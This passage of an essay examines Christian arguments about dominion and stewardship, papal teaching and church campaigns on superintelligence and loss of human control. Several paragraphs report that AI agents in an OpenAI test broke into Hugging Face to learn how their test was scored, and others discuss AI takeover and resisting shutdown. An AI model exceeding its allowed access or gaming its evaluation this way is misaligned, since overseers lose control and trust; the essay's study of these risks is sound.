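The appeal to disease is the strongest part of this case because we can identify people whom restraint would hurt. It also fits the parable of the servant who buried his money. But AlphaFold is a poor example against people who fear an AI takeover. It predicts the shapes of proteins and has no goals that could conflict with ours, so someone could support it and still oppose building a superintelligence. A defender of more general AI can reply that general AI may find cures that specialized tools never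 would. That may well be true, but then the case depends on a forecast of what general AI will do and how safely, which we can't get from Genesis.

### The limits these writers accept

None of these writers defends mastery without limits. Bird wants guardrails against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tells Christians not to "let AI become God-like in its power". Gaudet and Ogden write that human dominion is "derivative and accountable to God", and that AI must remain a servant. The Christian Transhumanist Association defines ruling as cultivating rather than exploiting, and thinks humans can rule well only to the extent that they resemble God. Willour mentions people who fall in love with chatbots and students who use them to cheat. He also distances himself from the futurist Bryan Johnson, who claims that "we are building God in the form of superintelligence". Primeau warns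 that many of AI's inventors seem to be under the spell of transhumanism, which he considers diabolical.

In American Reformer's *Vision and Abdication*, venture firm founder Nate Fischer comes closest to reading dominion as mastery. He thinks Americans have lost confidence in their right to rule, and calls for "a new Manifest Destiny for the digital age", a reference to the nineteenth-century belief that Americans were destined to settle the continent. He accuses Christian intellectuals of dodging responsibility by warning about "speculative doomsday scenarios". But even Fischer wants theology to guide technology and Americans to rule their machines "instead of being ruled by them". A Christian who claims an unlimited licence to build is hard to find, which fits Pew's finding that hardly any Americans believe God gave humans a right to use the earth without a duty to protect it.

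The more serious problem is that most of the limits concern people who misuse AI. Bird compares AI to a spade, which someone can use to dig or to hit someone over the head. Willour attributes misuse to traffickers and abusers, not to the Christians who use AI for good. Neither point covers the AI agents that knowingly went beyond their tasks to break into Hugging Face, since a spade cannot act on its own. Bird's warning about godlike power applies to a takeover, but he does not say how much power would be too much or how a developer could tell in time.

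### Dominion given to humans alone

The opposite argument appeared in April 2019, when the Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its roughly 65 initial signers included the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and Wayne Grudem, who had earlier argued that God would not have designed a fragile climate. As Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported, the signers denied that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God had "entrusted solely to humanity". They also denied that humans can hand over their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created".

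The signers were thinking mainly of problems other than an AI takeover. The statement has articles on privacy, work, sex and war, and ERLC's *What just happened?*, the commission's guide to the statement, raises the question of whether a self-driving car should put its passengers' lives first. David Brenner, a lawyer who helped found the group AI and Faith, praised the statement but found it stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon, thought it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI.

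In the last article, the signers say they do not fear the future, because nothing humans create can "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". Whether this rules out a machine takeover depends on what the image of God is. If the image is something about human nature, people living under machine rule would still have it, so the statement offers no protection against such rule. If it is the office of ruling for God, the signers may mean only that a machine could never hold the office rightfully, and a machine could still rule for a long time without that right.

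*Image and Artifact* (2026) develops the same ideas in 24 articles that each affirm one thing and deny another. It has much less authority than the 2019 statement. *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?*, by the same author, calls it a tentative draft, invites corrections and adds that such confessions are not the work of one person. *Image and Artifact* treats the making of tools, including computers, as a lawful use of dominion, but it denies that "technical possibility establishes moral permission". It also denies that history obeys "an impersonal technological inevitability", so a developer could not excuse a dangerous project by saying that someone would have built it anyway.

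The most useful article is about blame. However autonomous or opaque a system is, its makers and users remain responsible for the consequences they foresee or ought to foresee, and "the machine did it" will be no defence before Christ. This agrees with the steward's duty to give an account. But people can remain responsible for a system they no longer control. If an AI system escaped, its developers' guilt would not make everyone else any less helpless. The author also writes that a tool "does nothing of itself", which is reasonable for assigning guilt but does not describe AI agents that ignore their instructions well.

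The charge of abdication can also be a reason to build AI. *AI and the Cultural Mandate*, RealClearBooks' summary of a 2026 essay, starts with Adam naming the animals, which it interprets as giving order to creation. It argues that humans have been abdicating that work since the Fall, most recently to technocratic organizations, and that some uses of AI would make this worse. But it also argues that AI can "reassert human control" and revitalize American companies. Fischer similarly considers bureaucracy an early form of surrender to systems, and Christian scepticism about technology another.

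Fischer has a point if sceptics only complain and leave every decision to the engineers, but refusing to build something can also be an exercise of authority. The Israelites did not give up their rule over the land when they left it fallow every seventh year. A government that studied a dangerous system and forbade it would govern technology more actively than one that let companies build whatever they could sell.

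Politicians have begun to use the argument too. The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) reported in December that Maryland's Democratic governor thinks many people dislike AI because it means losing control over the dominion God gave to humanity. He may be right about some of them, but people who don't know the Genesis account can also dislike losing control.

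### Does delegating a task give up authority over it?

Humans delegate constantly, so the abdication argument needs an account of when delegation goes too far. In *A Technological Partnership in the Academy*, the second part of his Christian Scholar's Review essay, Fullman imagines Adam building a machine that cross-pollinates plants and helps him breed hybrids. He thinks Adam would still exercise dominion even as the machine became more efficient, and would abdicate it only if he let machines dictate his tasks and stopped carefully overseeing them.

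The story of Joseph in Genesis is a good example of delegation. Potiphar, an Egyptian official, puts Joseph in charge of everything he owns and concerns himself only with his own food. Joseph is plainly a gifted manager, but Potiphar keeps his authority because he can take back what he has given. When Potiphar's wife falsely accuses Joseph of assaulting her, Potiphar sends him to prison. Potiphar is wrong about Joseph, which shows that the power to dismiss a servant is of limited use to a master who cannot judge what the servant has done.

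By this standard, people keep their authority over a machine if they can stop it and understand enough to know when they should. A hospital can let AI read its X-rays as long as doctors check how often it is wrong and can stop using it. A manager who approves a thousand AI decisions a day without understanding any of them has little authority beyond the title. The boundary is hard to find in ordinary life. One reader told Fullman that he liked the distinction between AI that helps with work and AI that replaces it, but struggled to apply it. He ended up avoiding AI at his job and telling his children to avoid it in almost every circumstance.

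Humans could also lose their authority without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose one company lets AI run its purchasing and its competitors copy it to keep up. Each company could still switch its system off, but it might go bankrupt if it did, and a government that depended on all of them would hesitate to order a shutdown. If humanity as a whole is the trustee, believers have to consider the combined effect of all this delegation, which they can't see by looking at one company at a time.

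### Does dominion forbid superintelligence?

To conclude that Genesis forbids superintelligence, a believer must accept that God gave rule over the earth's creatures only to humans, that humans may not transfer that rule, and that building a superintelligence would transfer it.

The word "solely" in the 2019 statement does not come from Genesis. In Genesis 1, before God gives humans dominion, he makes the sun to rule the day and the moon to rule the night, so humans are not the only rulers there. But God appoints the sun and moon himself, and nothing in the chapter allows humans to appoint a new ruler over the creatures he has put under them. The second premise is part of the idea of a trust.

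The third premise is the weak one. Greater intelligence does not by itself give anyone authority, as Joseph's years in Potiphar's house show. If people could question a superintelligence, refuse its advice and turn it off, they could use it without surrendering their rule, much as a farmer can hire an agronomist who knows more than he does. The abdication argument therefore rules out building an AI that humans cannot control, or taking a serious risk of building one by mistake, but it does not rule out superintelligence as such.

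In practice, this may rule out superintelligence for now, because Hinton says nobody knows how to keep it under control. Some Christians already take this conditional position. In May 2025, the theologian Ted Peters co-signed an open letter to President Trump whose signers wanted AI to help cure diseases but objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as quoted in his Patheos article *AI and Public Theology* (2025). Peters also welcomes a later, secular appeal to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. A steward could accept both conditions, but while public support might justify building a machine that humans control, it could not justify handing the earth over to one, because the earth does not belong to the public.

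The argument from dominion differs from an argument about welfare. Someone who cared only about suffering might welcome a superintelligence that nobody could remove if it cured every disease, ended poverty and treated people kindly. A believer who thinks God appointed humans to govern the earth would have to object even if everyone were comfortable, because humans would have become dependants. Some people will consider this a reason to reject the doctrine, but if they prefer the machine, they would be trusting it to stay kind forever, with no remedy if it changed.

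Machines might also become more than tools. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that deleting an AI is currently no different morally from deleting old videos, but that this should change if humans create artificial life or even a compelling imitation of it. In that case, people should neither subjugate the machines nor worship them. This would add to a steward's duties without removing the need for control, just as a farmer has to care for his bull and also keep it fenced in.

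### Thiel's fear of a world tyranny

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, objects to the whole idea of restraining AI. He fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a world tyranny to prevent it. He describes this danger in terms of the Antichrist, the figure many Christians expect to deceive the world before Christ returns.

Thiel set out the reasoning in a 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in a 1900 story, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in a novel a few years later, imagined an Antichrist who comes to rule the world, but neither explained convincingly how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the explanation. Since 1945 people have had good reason to fear the end of the world, so a tyrant could take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising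 "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written that the world needs effective global governance to handle dangerous technologies. Thiel says such a government would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop everyone from programming dangerous AI.

A world government would have no rivals to check it, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Thiel suggested at Oxford in 2023 that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* He thinks technology is dangerous, but he told Hoover that stopping it is even more dangerous, because people in a society without growth would fight over what there is and turn to authoritarian rulers.

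His language has since become harsher. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes recordings of private lectures from 2025 in which he called this century's Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". In July 2026 he and Sam Wolfe published an essay on the subject in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) objects that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's businesses. USC Dornsife points out that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from surveillance tools that could make them possible.

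Thiel's financial interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Governments do use emergencies to gain powers and are often slow to give them back. Lichtenberg's better objection is that Thiel closes the debate. If people who want to regulate AI are working for the Antichrist, even unknowingly, nobody can discuss whether a particular regulation is any good.

The best reply is that Thiel should fear an AI takeover for the same reasons he fears a world state. A superintelligence outside human control would have no rival to check it, and nobody could move abroad to escape it. A single company or government that controlled one might be almost as hard to resist. Permanent tyranny is itself an existential risk, so people who want to prevent such risks already have reason to fear it. The abdication argument applies here too. If God gave dominion to all humans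 in common, they have no more right to surrender it to a human dictator than to a machine.

Many forms of restraint also stop short of world government. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests left every country that signed it independent. Christiano's proposed pause would begin with a few companies, and checking their compliance would not require monitoring keystrokes. Thiel's worry applies more strongly to a permanent ban. If computers and training methods kept improving until a small group could build a dangerous AI cheaply, governments would need much more intrusive policing to enforce the same rule. A steward therefore has a reason to prefer limits that expire unless governments renew them, that more than one government enforces, and that courts can overturn.

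Suppose an agreement would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5%, but add a 1% chance of a permanent human tyranny. Leaving aside its other drawbacks, the agreement is worth making unless the tyranny would be more than five times as bad as the takeover. If it added a 5% chance of tyranny, it would be worth making only if the tyranny would be less bad than the takeover. Thiel may believe that the real probabilities are closer to the second case, but he has not shown that they are.

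He may also think the danger from AI is small. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reconstructs his views, includes the premise that AI will not be very transformative. But in Aspen in June 2026, according to the National Catholic Reporter, he accused Pope Leo of serving the Chinese Communists because calls for regulation might slow America down in its AI race with China. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the premise, since losing the race would hardly matter if AI were not going to change much.

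Thiel told Hoover that we should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, partly because nobody worries about the Antichrist. Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls a similar claim in the First Things essay untrue. Even if Thiel were right, neglect would be a reason to study the danger, but it would not show that the Antichrist is likelier than Armageddon. In Solovyov's story, as Lichtenberg recounts it, an Orthodox elder exposes the Antichrist by asking what he believes about Christ, a question he cannot answer. His desire for peace does not give him away.

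In the Hoover interview, Thiel leaves room for a better answer. He prefers the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon" to the old slogan "one world or none" because both options are plainly bad, which makes people look for a third. He also advises countries to choose trade negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because they will pay attention to the details. A government that wanted an AI treaty could likewise send a negotiator who deeply distrusts world government.

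## Catholic teaching from climate to AI

Pope Leo XIV had just published an encyclical on AI when Thiel accused him of serving the Chinese Communists. An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the whole church and one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Leo took much of his argument from his predecessor, Francis, who had developed it eleven years earlier to explain why people damage the environment.

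### Dominion without mastery

In *Laudato si'*, Francis (2015) answers Lynn White's charge against Christianity without naming White. He admits that Christians have sometimes misread scripture, but denies that dominion justifies "absolute domination over other creatures". He reads the command to rule in Genesis 1 alongside the command to till and keep the garden in Genesis 2, and takes "keeping" to mean caring, protecting and preserving. He concludes that dominion properly means responsible stewardship. A defender of mastery could reply that Francis assumes without argument that the gentler verbs should guide the reading of the harsher ones. Still, he gives Catholics an official interpretation, which evangelicals do not have.

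Francis also borrows from the kinship reading, describing creatures as a kind of "universal family" in which each has its own value. But he does not put humans on the same level as other creatures, because he thinks people who see humans as just one being among others feel less responsible for the world. He adds that God calls humans to lead all creatures back to their Creator. As in Ratzinger's theology, God therefore has a reason to want humans on earth beyond their care for it.

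Francis regards solidarity with future generations as a matter of justice, since each generation has the earth on loan and must hand it on. He asks, "What need does the earth have of us?", and replies that our dignity depends on whether we leave a habitable planet behind. He does not multiply future lives by probabilities, so his argument is just as strong if history is short. But he assumes that somebody will be there to inherit the planet. He comes closest to stating a duty to ensure this when he quotes Benedict XVI's statement that the Church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Just before the quotation, he warns that human freedom can lead to "decadence and mutual destruction", so he may have moral ruin in mind as much as death.

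### The technocratic paradigm

Francis thinks environmental damage comes from a habit of mind he calls the technocratic paradigm. People have always changed nature, but for a long time they worked with what it offered. Now, he argues, they treat everything as raw material to control, and try to extract as much from it as possible. The habit spreads from how people treat nature to the economy, where businesses accept every technical advance that promises a profit, and finally to how people treat one another. He denies that technology is neutral, because the things people build shape how everyone else has to live, often to suit the groups that own them.

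He concludes that treating environmental problems one at a time with technical remedies hides their common cause. He distrusts carbon credit trading partly for this reason, since it could let rich countries keep consuming as before. The evangelical climate campaigners, by contrast, had made cap and trade their main proposal.

Francis gives a counterexample to his own call for a "bold cultural revolution". He praises the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which protect the ozone layer, and says ozone depletion seems to be on its way to a solution. Governments achieved this by restricting particular chemicals, without a cultural revolution. A narrow rule can evidently prevent damage to the whole planet without changing the habit of mind behind it. That is encouraging for anyone who fears a catastrophe within a few years, since cultures rarely change that fast.

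Francis is grateful for technology such as modern medicine, and he finds beauty in aircraft and skyscrapers. Nobody wants to return to the Stone Age, he writes, but people need to slow down. He fears power without the wisdom to use it. "Never has humanity had such power over itself," he writes, and he considers it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to hold that power. His examples already include nuclear bombs and information technology.

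Francis (2023) extended the argument to AI in *Laudate Deum*, an exhortation (a less formal kind of papal document) on the climate crisis. According to the Catholic magazine Omnes, he said that advances such as AI had strengthened many people's belief in progress and in absolute human power, and pointed out that even this technology needs natural resources such as lithium. At this stage he treated AI as another symptom of the attitude that was ruining the climate, not as something that might itself cause a catastrophe.

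### The passage on existential risk

*Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a note on AI that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved. Its section on war uses the term "existential risk" just after calling for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human intervention. The note says it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. It reports that some AI researchers therefore fear the technology could wipe out whole regions or even the human race, and it calls for this danger to be taken seriously.

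*Antiqua et Nova* describes AI as a tool that extends human power and calls the possibility that malicious people might misuse it a "more immediate and pressing" concern. It then returns to the larger danger, citing John Paul II's remark that people could turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble, and calls for a clear stand against every use of technology that inherently threatens human life.

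This acknowledgement matters because it shows that a Catholic who worries about extinction by AI is raising a concern the Church already recognises. But the document uses the term loosely, since the destruction of one region would not be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. It also divides the danger into weapons and malicious users. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither category, because the agents had no weapons and no malicious person told them to find out how their test was scored.

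They recommend that families, companies and governments respond to AI as its effects on society become clearer. This advice is better suited to smaller harms, such as those chatbots might cause in schools, than to extinction, which would leave nobody to respond.

The Vatican discusses humans ceding control to machines mostly as a form of idolatry. It warns that people who treat AI as a being greater than themselves end up enslaved to their own work. But a developer could avoid idolizing AI and still lose control of a system he had built.

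### Leo's two building sites

Leo XIV signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, the letter on industrial workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. In it, he compares two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one technology build a tower to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to repair. Leo XIV thinks humanity must choose which project its work on AI will resemble.

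He begins with stewardship, writing that scientific discoveries are talents humanity has received so that they may bear fruit. He cites the parable of the servant who buried his money, which weighs strongly against simply refusing a technology. But he immediately adds that technology can divide and exclude as well as heal, and he does not discuss whether a steward may ever risk everything he has received.

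Catholics have long taught that God gave the earth's goods to everyone, so private owners hold them in trust and must use them for the common good. Leo now counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among these goods. A company that owns a powerful AI model therefore has duties to people who will never be its customers, including those not yet born.

Leo repeats Francis's account of the technocratic paradigm and argues that AI is helping it spread. Like Francis, he quotes the theologian Romano Guardini's remark that modern people have not learned to use power well. He recalls that Paul VI warned in 1970 that scientific progress without moral progress would eventually turn against humanity. Leo pays more attention than Francis did to who holds power. Governments once directed most innovation, he writes, but private companies now lead it, and many have more resources than governments.

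### A slower pace and "disarmed" AI

Leo observes that today's AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers create a framework within which the system grows, instead of designing every detail, and much of what happens inside it remains unknown even to them. This is one of the strongest reasons to fear losing control, since people cannot reliably oversee what they do not understand. Leo draws a milder conclusion, that scientists need to do more research and everyone needs to exercise moral judgement.

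He does think that adopting AI more slowly can be "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. That is close to saying that a good steward sometimes waits. But "adopting" AI does not include developing it. During a test by OpenAI, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a hospital or school could not have prevented this by waiting another year to buy AI. Christiano's proposed pause applies to the earlier stage, when companies improve how they train their systems.

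Leo's main objection to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is that a few companies would choose the values. He wants people to discuss those values openly and judge them by shared standards of justice. Most researchers who fear an AI takeover have a more basic worry, that developers do not know how to make a very capable system reliably follow any values. Both concerns are reasonable, and solving one would leave the other. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could make that owner a tyrant, and even a fair public debate about values would achieve nothing if the system ignored the result. Leo's argument resembles Francis's warning about technical remedies, because in both cases engineers solve a narrow problem and leave the distribution of power unchanged.

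Leo then asks the world to "disarm" AI. He means that companies and governments should stop competing for more powerful algorithms and larger collections of data in order to dominate one another. He argues that having the best technology does not by itself give anyone the right to govern. He calls disarming AI "ecological in the deepest sense" because AI has become an environment people live in, and so a new part of the common home that Francis wrote about.

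This is where Leo most directly applies the environmental teaching to AI. He had spoken to a conference on AI and the care of our common home in December 2025, and a note in *Magnifica Humanitas* refers to that speech. Catholic environmentalists took up the encyclical quickly. On the day Leo presented it, Laudato Si' Action Platform's *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) recommended it to people working for "ecological conversion".

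The comparison with an environment works well for misinformation or for automated decisions about jobs and loans, which affect people who never chose to use AI. It works less well for an AI takeover, because an AI might resist attempts to stop it, while a polluted river does not resist being cleaned. The word "disarm" suits that danger better. But Leo does not explain how rival companies could check that the others had stopped racing, which is harder than counting warheads because a company can improve an algorithm without any outward sign.

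### Does Leo argue from extinction?

Leo's central fear is that people will treat one another as data, as means to an end or as machines in need of improvement, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also identified as the core of the letter. He never argues that AI might kill everyone, and the wrongs he describes can be condemned without a forecast because they already exist. He writes about algorithms that refuse someone a job when nobody has to answer for the decision, workers who label disturbing material for very low pay, and children in dangerous mines who supply the minerals for computer chips.

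Pope Leo's chapter on war is where an argument from extinction would be most likely to appear. He mentions weapons "capable of destroying all of humanity" there, but he means nuclear weapons. He calls it a mistake to think that security requires nuclear deterrence, going well beyond the American bishops, who conditionally accepted it in 1983. He worries that AI weapons will make war quicker, more impersonal and easier to start. He grants that AI can also protect civilians, and Religion News Service's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* suggests that he may have been thinking of Ukraine's defensive drones. In this part of the letter he cites two paragraphs of *Antiqua et nova*, one on how autonomous weapons make war easier and one on the need for strict ethical scrutiny. He does not cite the paragraph between them, which is about existential risk.

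Leo has not rejected that paragraph. He says he will not attempt a full treatment of AI because authoritative ones already exist, and he lists *Antiqua et nova* among them. But his case for restraining AI does not depend on that paragraph.

He comes closest to the subject when he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He is arguing against people who want to use technology to carry humans beyond their present nature, so he has chosen replacement in mind. By the same principle, a machine takeover would also be wrong, and his reason would apply however intelligent the machines were. He says that humans can love and form relationships, while AI systems have no body, conscience, joy or pain. If he is right, machines that outlived us would not preserve what makes humans valuable. He makes these claims about AI more confidently than his own account seems to allow, since he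 also says that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems. He would probably reply that love requires a body and a life among other people, whatever scientists find inside the machine.

One of his rules for war could also apply outside it. He says people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI, because moral judgement requires a conscience and someone who takes responsibility. Giving AI permanent control over a country or the world would be such an irreversible decision. In its guide to the letter, the American bishops' conference (USCCB) supports the rule with a verse from Psalm 115, in which God gives the earth to the children of Adam, so the argument rests on dominion as well as conscience. However, the rule only forbids people to hand decisions over, and an AI system might take control without anyone's permission. To cover that case, a Catholic would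 have to add that developers must not recklessly create a system that could do so.

### The missing premise

The argument from stewardship to human survival depends on the premise that God has placed humans themselves in human care, and both popes affirm it. Francis quotes John Paul II's remark that "man too is God's gift to man". Leo writes that people are not just neighbours but "entrusted to each other".

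Neither pope applies the idea to the survival of the species. In the passage Francis quotes, John Paul concludes that humans must respect their own moral nature, and Leo concludes that they should help one another. But a Catholic could combine this idea with the duty to protect humanity from self-destruction and the Vatican's statement that existential risk deserves serious attention. This would be a fairly complete argument from official teaching, but it would still lack a judgement about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which popes have no special ability to make. The argument would also be the Catholic's own inference, not something Leo has taught.

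In some ways, Leo's argument from dignity is more useful than an argument from extinction. It covers a future in which everyone survives but a company or a machine makes all the important decisions. It also gives people who think a takeover is impossible a reason to support independent oversight and an end to the race. But it doesn't help anyone set priorities. Respect for human dignity requires both preventing an uncertain catastrophe and protecting workers whom companies are exploiting now, and a government with a limited budget for AI policy has to decide how much to spend on each.

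### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Thiel was right that Leo wants to slow the AI race, but Leo favours neither side and asks every country and company to stop competing for dominance. Leo also shares some of Thiel's fear of a world state. He dislikes Babel because everyone there speaks one language and moves in one direction, and he wants families, local communities and nations to keep making the decisions they can make for themselves.

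A stronger objection is that Leo, who calls the delay "care", does not count the patients who might die waiting for a cure. He answers part of this by pointing out that medical advances often fail to reach most of the world, so faster research does not automatically help the poor. But a treatment must exist before it can reach anyone. The Christian Transhumanist Association, which considers disease and death failures of human rule, would also reject his claim that people often grow through their limits. Leo agrees that it is right to relieve suffering, but he objects to treating every illness and weakness as merely a defect. A doctor could accept that objection and still do as much to cure patients.

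Anyone who shares Christiano's fears will think the letter has its priorities wrong. Leo writes at length about schools, jobs and misinformation, but if humans lose control of AI within three years, none of his reforms will have time to work. His timing partly excuses him, since he signed the letter two months before the break-in at Hugging Face and six months before Christiano's warning in Toronto. He even said that anything he wrote about AI might soon be out of date. But the Vatican had already reported researchers' fears of extinction in January 2025, so he could have addressed them.

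This omission could matter in practice, because Leo wants to free AI from monopolies and give everyone access to it. Christiano wants developers to pause until they can keep their training algorithms from being stolen. If those algorithms could help a small group build an uncontrollable system, sharing them widely would be dangerous, even if it seemed fair. A steward can partly reconcile the two aims by sharing the benefits of AI, and the power to decide how people use it, while keeping the most dangerous methods secret. Governments already treat nuclear technology in a similar way, helping other countries build power stations without giving them bomb designs.

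## Church campaigns on advanced AI since 2025

A year before Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, American evangelicals wrote to President Trump about machines that nobody can control. Religious leaders have since signed appeals on superintelligence, chatbots, state laws and autonomous weapons. Some people signed several of these, but the requests and reasons differed between appeals.

### From an advisory council to a prohibition

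Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump a letter about AI on 21 May 2025. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, notes that Moore, who founded a public relations firm, sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration. In the letter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and asked him to convene an advisory council, including people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed.

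The signers insisted that America must win the AI race and said they did not want AI to slow down. They also opposed building machines smarter than humans before anyone knows how to control them. These aims conflict if the quickest way to win is to build such a machine. A country could race to develop medical tools without pursuing superintelligence, but the signers did not say what America should do if China pursued it.

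Five months later, Moore signed an appeal for a much stronger measure, a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, published the appeal, which Ted Peters welcomed, on 22 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported the launch that morning, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* confirms the date, though the press release on the institute's website is now dated 27 March 2026. The other signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI.

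On the same day, Jewish and Christian leaders signed a statement at the end of a summit on AI ethics in Rome. Deseret News (2025) put the group at about 40 people, including evangelicals, Catholics, Jews and Latter-day Saints. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the "collective moral red line" they drew against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. These conditions are so close to the institute's that the drafters probably knew of each other's work. Moore and Kim signed both texts.

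Most of the Rome statement is about how AI systems should behave now. Its five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Tyler Deaton, whose American Security Foundation sponsored the summit, called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom. Participants agreed to support a tool that four religious universities would design to grade chatbots on how accurately they describe faith. In its account of the summit, the National Association of Evangelicals listed the five principles and the protections for children but did not mention superintelligence or Kim's endorsement of a red line.

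On 24 November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI. Supporters wanted to attach it to a must-pass defence bill, although lawmakers had voted down an earlier version by 99 to 1. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter, in which the signers wanted states to remain free to protect children from predatory online environments and workers from opaque automated decisions. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

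Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026) reported another letter in April 2026. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* says the letter's 20 signers thought the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was too vague. They argued from conscience that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine".

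Catholics have also worked through their own institutions. On 2 June, the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what Leo's encyclical implied for AI policy (Desciak 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). In September, the American bishops formed a task force on AI and met technology leaders (Christian 2026, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*). When several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown that month, two Catholic specialists said the calls were worth heeding (Christian 2026, *Experts*). Those executives were asking for more restraint than Moore and Rodriguez had in May 2025.

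### How often stewardship carries the argument

The main appeals rest on different reasons, and few of them have much to do with the belief that God owns the world.

| Appeal | Main reasons | Use of stewardship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Human control, the value of work, Trump's providential role | None |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Safety, control, public consent | None |
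| Rome statement, October 2025 | Human dignity, the image of God | One of several human responsibilities |
| Letter to Congress, November 2025 | Children, workers, the rights of states | AI as "a tool to be stewarded wisely" |
| Faith Leaders for Secure AI, 2026 | Human dignity, the watchman's duty | None |

Two of the five mention stewardship, but neither bases its argument on it. The signers in Rome wrote that people have a responsibility, to God and to themselves, "to steward our humanity and our world". This comes close to the missing premise that God has put humans themselves in human care. But "our humanity" can mean human nature as well as the human species, and the signers probably meant human nature, since they went on to discuss human rights. They based their red line on the claim that AI can truly serve humanity only if it remains a tool, rather than on stewardship.

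In the November letter, people must steward AI itself. Churches talk about money in a similar way, as something powerful that a believer should use well. This view supports rules against harmful uses, but someone who thinks only about using a tool well may never ask whether anyone should build it.

The campaigns rely more on human dignity than on dominion. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal, Kim starts from the royal reading of Genesis but mainly takes from it the equal worth of every person, "slave and sovereign" alike. He could also have taken from it the office of ruling for God, which would have given him a direct argument against letting machines rule. Benanti comes nearer to that argument in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, where he asks for binding treaties and independent oversight so that machines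 "remain our servants", but he too appeals to dignity and rights.

Moore and Rodriguez claimed, without giving examples, that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work. They could have cited Genesis 2:15, where God gives the man work in the garden before anyone has sinned. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, explained the concern better to Chow (2025) in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*. He said labour matters for the inner growth and community ties it fosters as well as for its products, so paying displaced workers is not enough.

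AI is already harming children. Baggot has counselled Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Legislators can respond to such cases with specific prohibitions, which may be why these appeals so often mention protecting children. A law on chatbots for teenagers would do little to stop an AI takeover, but it might help establish that governments can regulate AI companies.

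The watchman is the one image in these appeals that is mainly about a danger still to come. It appears in *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, The Alliance for Secure AI's draft web page for a coalition of clergy. The organizers tell pastors that the prophets called them "to name a danger before it arrives". In Ezekiel 33, a watchman who sees an army coming and doesn't blow the trumpet is guilty of the deaths that follow, but if he blows it, people who ignore the warning are responsible for their own deaths.

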